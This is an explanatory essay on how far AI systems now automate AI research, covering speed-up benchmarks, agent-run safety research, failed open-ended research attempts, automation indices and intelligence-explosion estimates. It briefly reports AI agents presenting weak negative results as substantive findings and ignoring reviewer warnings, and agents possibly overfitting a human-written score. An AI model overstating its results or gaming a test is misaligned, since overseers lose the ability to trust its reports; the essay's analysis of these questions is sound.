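Whenever Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, releases a new model, it gives the model some code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, and the result has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, lists average speed-ups of 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 for Opus 4.5 in November, 30 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 for Claude Mythos Preview in April. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

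Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes Claude as superhuman at this kind of work. According to a footnote, the speed-up depends heavily on how much the original code could be improved, and real training runs would not speed up by the same factor.

The comparison covers only eight hours of human work. A fourfold speed-up is two doublings and a 52-fold one is about 5.7, so someone who kept doubling the speed every two to four hours would reach 52-fold in 11 to 23 hours. In practice, the easy improvements come first, so a person would slow down and might need weeks or never get there. Only a test that gave specialists a month or more could reveal a qualitative difference between them and the AI.

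Anthropic's other examples are also about speed. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, a job that would normally take two to three days. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. People could have done the work in both cases, and the times they would have needed are staff estimates rather than measurements.

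### Numbers: many agents on one problem

An agent is an AI system that can use tools and carry out many steps by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other.

The score measures how much of the gap is closed between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. If those two results were 60 and 80 per cent, closing a quarter of the gap would mean reaching 65. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

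If each of the two people worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as much working time. Their lead could therefore come from better ideas or just from more attempts. A fairer test would have given 20 people the same week. The agents also had a scoring rule that people had written, and many attempts to raise one score tend to produce methods suited to that particular test. Some of the agents' gain may have come from this, which would help explain why the winning methods did not transfer cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic sells.

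Results on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one, are less one-sided. In PostTrainBench, AI agents try to improve small models' scores on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. According to Clark, models trained by the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent by April 2026, while versions trained by companies' own researchers scored 51 per cent. The agents had a fixed time limit, unlike the companies' researchers.

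*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the whole post-training of a medium-sized model for several weeks with no human involved. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth of about 4,000. Partway through, its internal test scores were reaching record highs while its external test results had stopped improving. The system detected this and began treating a high internal score as a reason for doubting a change.

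That is an important part of good research, because a researcher who trusts a misleading test can waste months. But people had chosen the goal and what the system could change, and the system had an external score that could reveal a misleading test.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that, like most, don't come with a score. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for computing and full access to the web, but it couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference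 submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

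The agents proposed directions much like those the original authors had taken, so a shortage of ideas was not the main problem. They then rejected these directions after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. If a test has only a one-in-five chance of detecting a real effect, a negative result is weak evidence against that effect, but the agents presented results of this kind as substantive findings.

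The agents also failed to act on warnings. Each sent its drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they had more than half of their model budget left at the end. They didn't go back to fix failures they had been told about, unlike the weaker researcher in the earlier ten-step example, who could make up ground by retrying each failed step.

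The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to work on, and no human team tried the questions under the same limit. A good researcher might fail that test too, but probably wouldn't leave half the budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, so the failures don't seem to be limited to one model. Developers have since released stronger models, including some that the group plans to test.

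In 2025, one of three papers from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold in anonymous review at a conference workshop. But reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. Machines can also produce papers cheaply, so an acceptance, like a solved Erdős problem, is weak evidence of a system's ability unless the developer also reports the failed attempts.

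### Research taste: predicting what will work

Choosing experiments well matters most when computing power is scarce. Anthropic tested a small part of this skill using 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5's suggestion was judged better 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

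Because the researcher had chosen badly in all these cases, even an ordinary alternative had a good chance of looking better. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If the 64 per cent win rate after bad choices and the 20 per cent rate after good ones held everywhere, a model that always replaced the researcher's choice would come out ahead only if the researcher had chosen badly in more than 68 per cent of cases. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent in five months is still a sign of improvement, since both models faced the same moments.

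Other studies test whether models can predict which research ideas will succeed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study as evidence that AI systems can sometimes do this more accurately than human experts. Chen and colleagues' survey describes less favourable results from SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, each with human reviewers' ratings of how sound it was. All twelve leading models tested tended to be too optimistic, and the survey repeats the benchmark study's conclusion that they are not yet reliable as a first filter.

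These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose one proposal in ten is good, and a model approves 90 per cent of the good ones and 60 per cent of the bad ones. Only about 14 per cent of the proposals it approves will be good, so it is nearly useless as a filter. But if the same model usually rates good proposals above bad ones, its high approval rate does no harm when a company can run only ten experiments and picks the ten with the highest ratings. When experiments are scarce, the model needs to rank ideas well. Reviewers' ratings are also opinions about a proposal rather than facts like the result of an experiment.

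### Choosing the question

Chen and colleagues think AI systems lack the ability to set a direction for research, and they divide that ability into two parts. One is judging whether a proposed direction is sound, which benchmarks can test. The other is deciding which questions to consider at all, and noticing when a question is no longer worth answering. A system could do excellent work on the wrong problem, and its scores would not reveal the mistake even if they measured success accurately.

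Their survey found that self-improvement works best where a computer can check the results, as in coding and mathematics, and worst where success is a matter of judgement. This helps explain why agents did so well on the training code and so badly on the two papers. The survey is weaker evidence about the best systems, because it covers only published research and AI companies keep much of their work private. Its discussion of direction-setting also starts from Anthropic's own account of what Claude can't yet do, so the survey and that account are not independent evidence on this point.

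People inside the companies disagree more about how much this ability matters than about whether machines lack it. Clark thinks AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but may not need to. In his view, AI research rarely depends on an idea as original as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and researchers mostly make a working system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. He expects machines to do that well enough to keep improving themselves, though more slowly than if they had new insights.

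Clark's view supports the case for automated research but not the claim that a smarter machine would do what people can't. If progress is mostly patient repair, a large enough human staff could do it too, and the machine's advantage is quantitative. A qualitative advantage is more likely if progress depends on rare insights, but Clark thinks current systems are weakest there. However, progress can look like patient repair because the rare insights came earlier, and the machines are now making larger and better versions of a design that people invented in 2017.

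### How much of the work machines do

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value.

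In September 2026 the company published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index grades the company's research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent, and none of the work reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

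If the 26 per cent of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be higher, because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, or lower, because people have to check what the agents produce. Anthropic has already found that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard way to measure this share and that AI systems helped rate AI-generated work. An index like this also needs a way to weigh a week of debugging against the five-minute decision to start a project. If it is based on time or number of tasks, AI could lead most of the work while people still made nearly all the important choices.

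OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, with people still setting the priorities. That month it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had succeeded, by its own measurements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

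The two companies' figures can't be ranked against each other, because OpenAI's milestone is about how long a task its system can do, while Anthropic's index is about how much of the company's work its system does. Both companies say that people still choose the direction of the research. Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

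Both companies made these measurements themselves, and both benefit if investors believe that their systems are speeding up research. They also have reasons to be careful, since a claim of rapid self-improvement invites regulation. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that there is too little evidence to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

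### Whether research goes twice as fast

Anthropic judged in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This seems to conflict with a March survey of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

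Because of the limits on experiments, even a real fourfold gain in each person's productivity might not double the pace of research. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress this way would require about a fortyfold gain, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues instead that speeding up staff about fivefold would be enough, and that a fortyfold speedup would far more than double progress.

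In the economic formula used earlier, with equal weights on compute and labour, Anthropic's figure implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.51 and Redwood's about 0.75. Both lie in the range implied by the AI company employees whom Forethought interviewed. A fourfold gain for staff makes research about 1.6 times as fast with the lower value and about 1.8 times as fast with the higher one. Both speeds are "significantly faster" but less than double, so Anthropic's August estimate doesn't show which elasticity is right. The difference matters much more later, as AI adds more labour. With unlimited labour, research could go only about twice as fast with the lower value, compared with eight times as fast with the higher one.

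METR sent evaluators into Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. A summary by the website Globaia says the pace of progress roughly doubled, apparently for improvement on well-specified tasks. If the summary is accurate, this estimate is the most recent and depends least on the company's own judgement. It would also be compatible with Anthropic's lower figure for research as a whole, because machines do best on well-specified tasks.

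A doubling would not by itself start an intelligence explosion. In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham and his colleagues ask when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any increase in people, computers or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues use that analysis to conclude that the gains so far fall short of the necessary level, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. A better answer would require figures that companies mostly keep private, on how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

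### Where researchers disagree

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers agreed that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, and most expected AI to go from helping programmers to developing AI by itself. They disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

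Company researchers see unreleased systems and know how their own laboratories work, but they may have joined because they already expected fast progress. The sample can't separate these explanations. The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. They found many of the 25 through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal recommendations.

In the interviews, held in August and September 2025, a scientist at one of the companies thought that a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at AI research, and might need only a little more work to become superhuman at it. Models have since largely become that good at coding. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 could do all the coding and still produced research that experts rejected, which suggests that the remaining step is larger than the scientist thought. Progress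 might still be quick, since Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks at Anthropic, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76 per cent.

Chan's 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Clark. Together they conclude that AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggests this could set off an intelligence explosion. They ask governments to require more information from companies, develop ways to slow or limit automated research, and prepare for its effects.

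Part of their case is the number of AI researchers that could run at once. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. On one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. They divide the first figure by the second to get the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and it leaves out the computing power its experiments would need.

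They also estimate how fast progress might accelerate once machines do all the research. In their equation, software quality *A* grows at a proportional rate of *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*), where *λ* measures how much additional researchers contribute and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Averages from three areas of AI research give *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. Each doubling of *A* then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress by then is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

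The authors stress that the calculation ignores limits on computing power and data, and the uncertainty in the underlying estimates is wide enough to include a slowdown. The calculation also assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in direct proportion to *A*, even when *A* rises because the systems have become more able rather than cheaper to run. The authors call that assumption potentially questionable and, like Tadepalli, doubt that enough mediocre researchers can always replace one genius. If mediocre researchers can't, more able systems would speed up research by more than the equation predicts. The authors offer this as a possibility, not a finding, and it is close to the claim that a slightly smarter system would be far better at the work.

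### Whether a mind has now built a better one

These systems weaken the argument from no precedent. El Louadi's 2025 claim that no model had ever proposed and tested a new design of its own is now doubtful, at least for modest designs. Chen and colleagues describe a system that discovers new algorithms for training language models. Google's AlphaEvolve found faster ways to multiply matrices, which is most of the computation in training an AI, and Google used AlphaEvolve's discoveries in its own AI infrastructure. Anthropic's older models did a great deal of work that went into its newer ones.

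In all of these cases, though, people chose the goal and usually the measure of success. When a company builds a better model with help from the previous one, people and machines are doing the work together. This fits Chollet's view of an AI as one more contributor to civilisation. But one company's gain of less than double, which appeared within about two years, is a small departure from his expectation that the pace would stay much the same.

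The strict claim that no mind has independently designed a mind smarter than itself is therefore weaker than it was in 2017, but still unrefuted. In the earlier calculation, the absence of partial successes counted slightly against the view that a smarter mind could design a better one. AI systems have now produced some partial successes, but these are weaker evidence than they might have been, because the systems succeeded where they could easily check their work, which both sides could have expected.

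A formal result described by Chen and colleagues doesn't rule out the kind of improvement at issue here, although someone could also use it to defend the strict claim. The result is that a system which only revises itself internally, however many times, stays within the same class of computation. That class is very broad, and the differences between an ape and a human, or between two generations of Claude, presumably all lie inside it.

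A clear refutation would be an AI system that chose its own line of research and trained a more capable successor, with no person directing the work. Clark thinks there is a more than 60 per cent chance that this will be possible by the end of 2028. He expects someone to demonstrate it earlier with a small model, since the most advanced models cost far more to train and depend on the work of many people. Even that would break the precedent, but the system might do all of the work itself and still be no better at research than a competent human.
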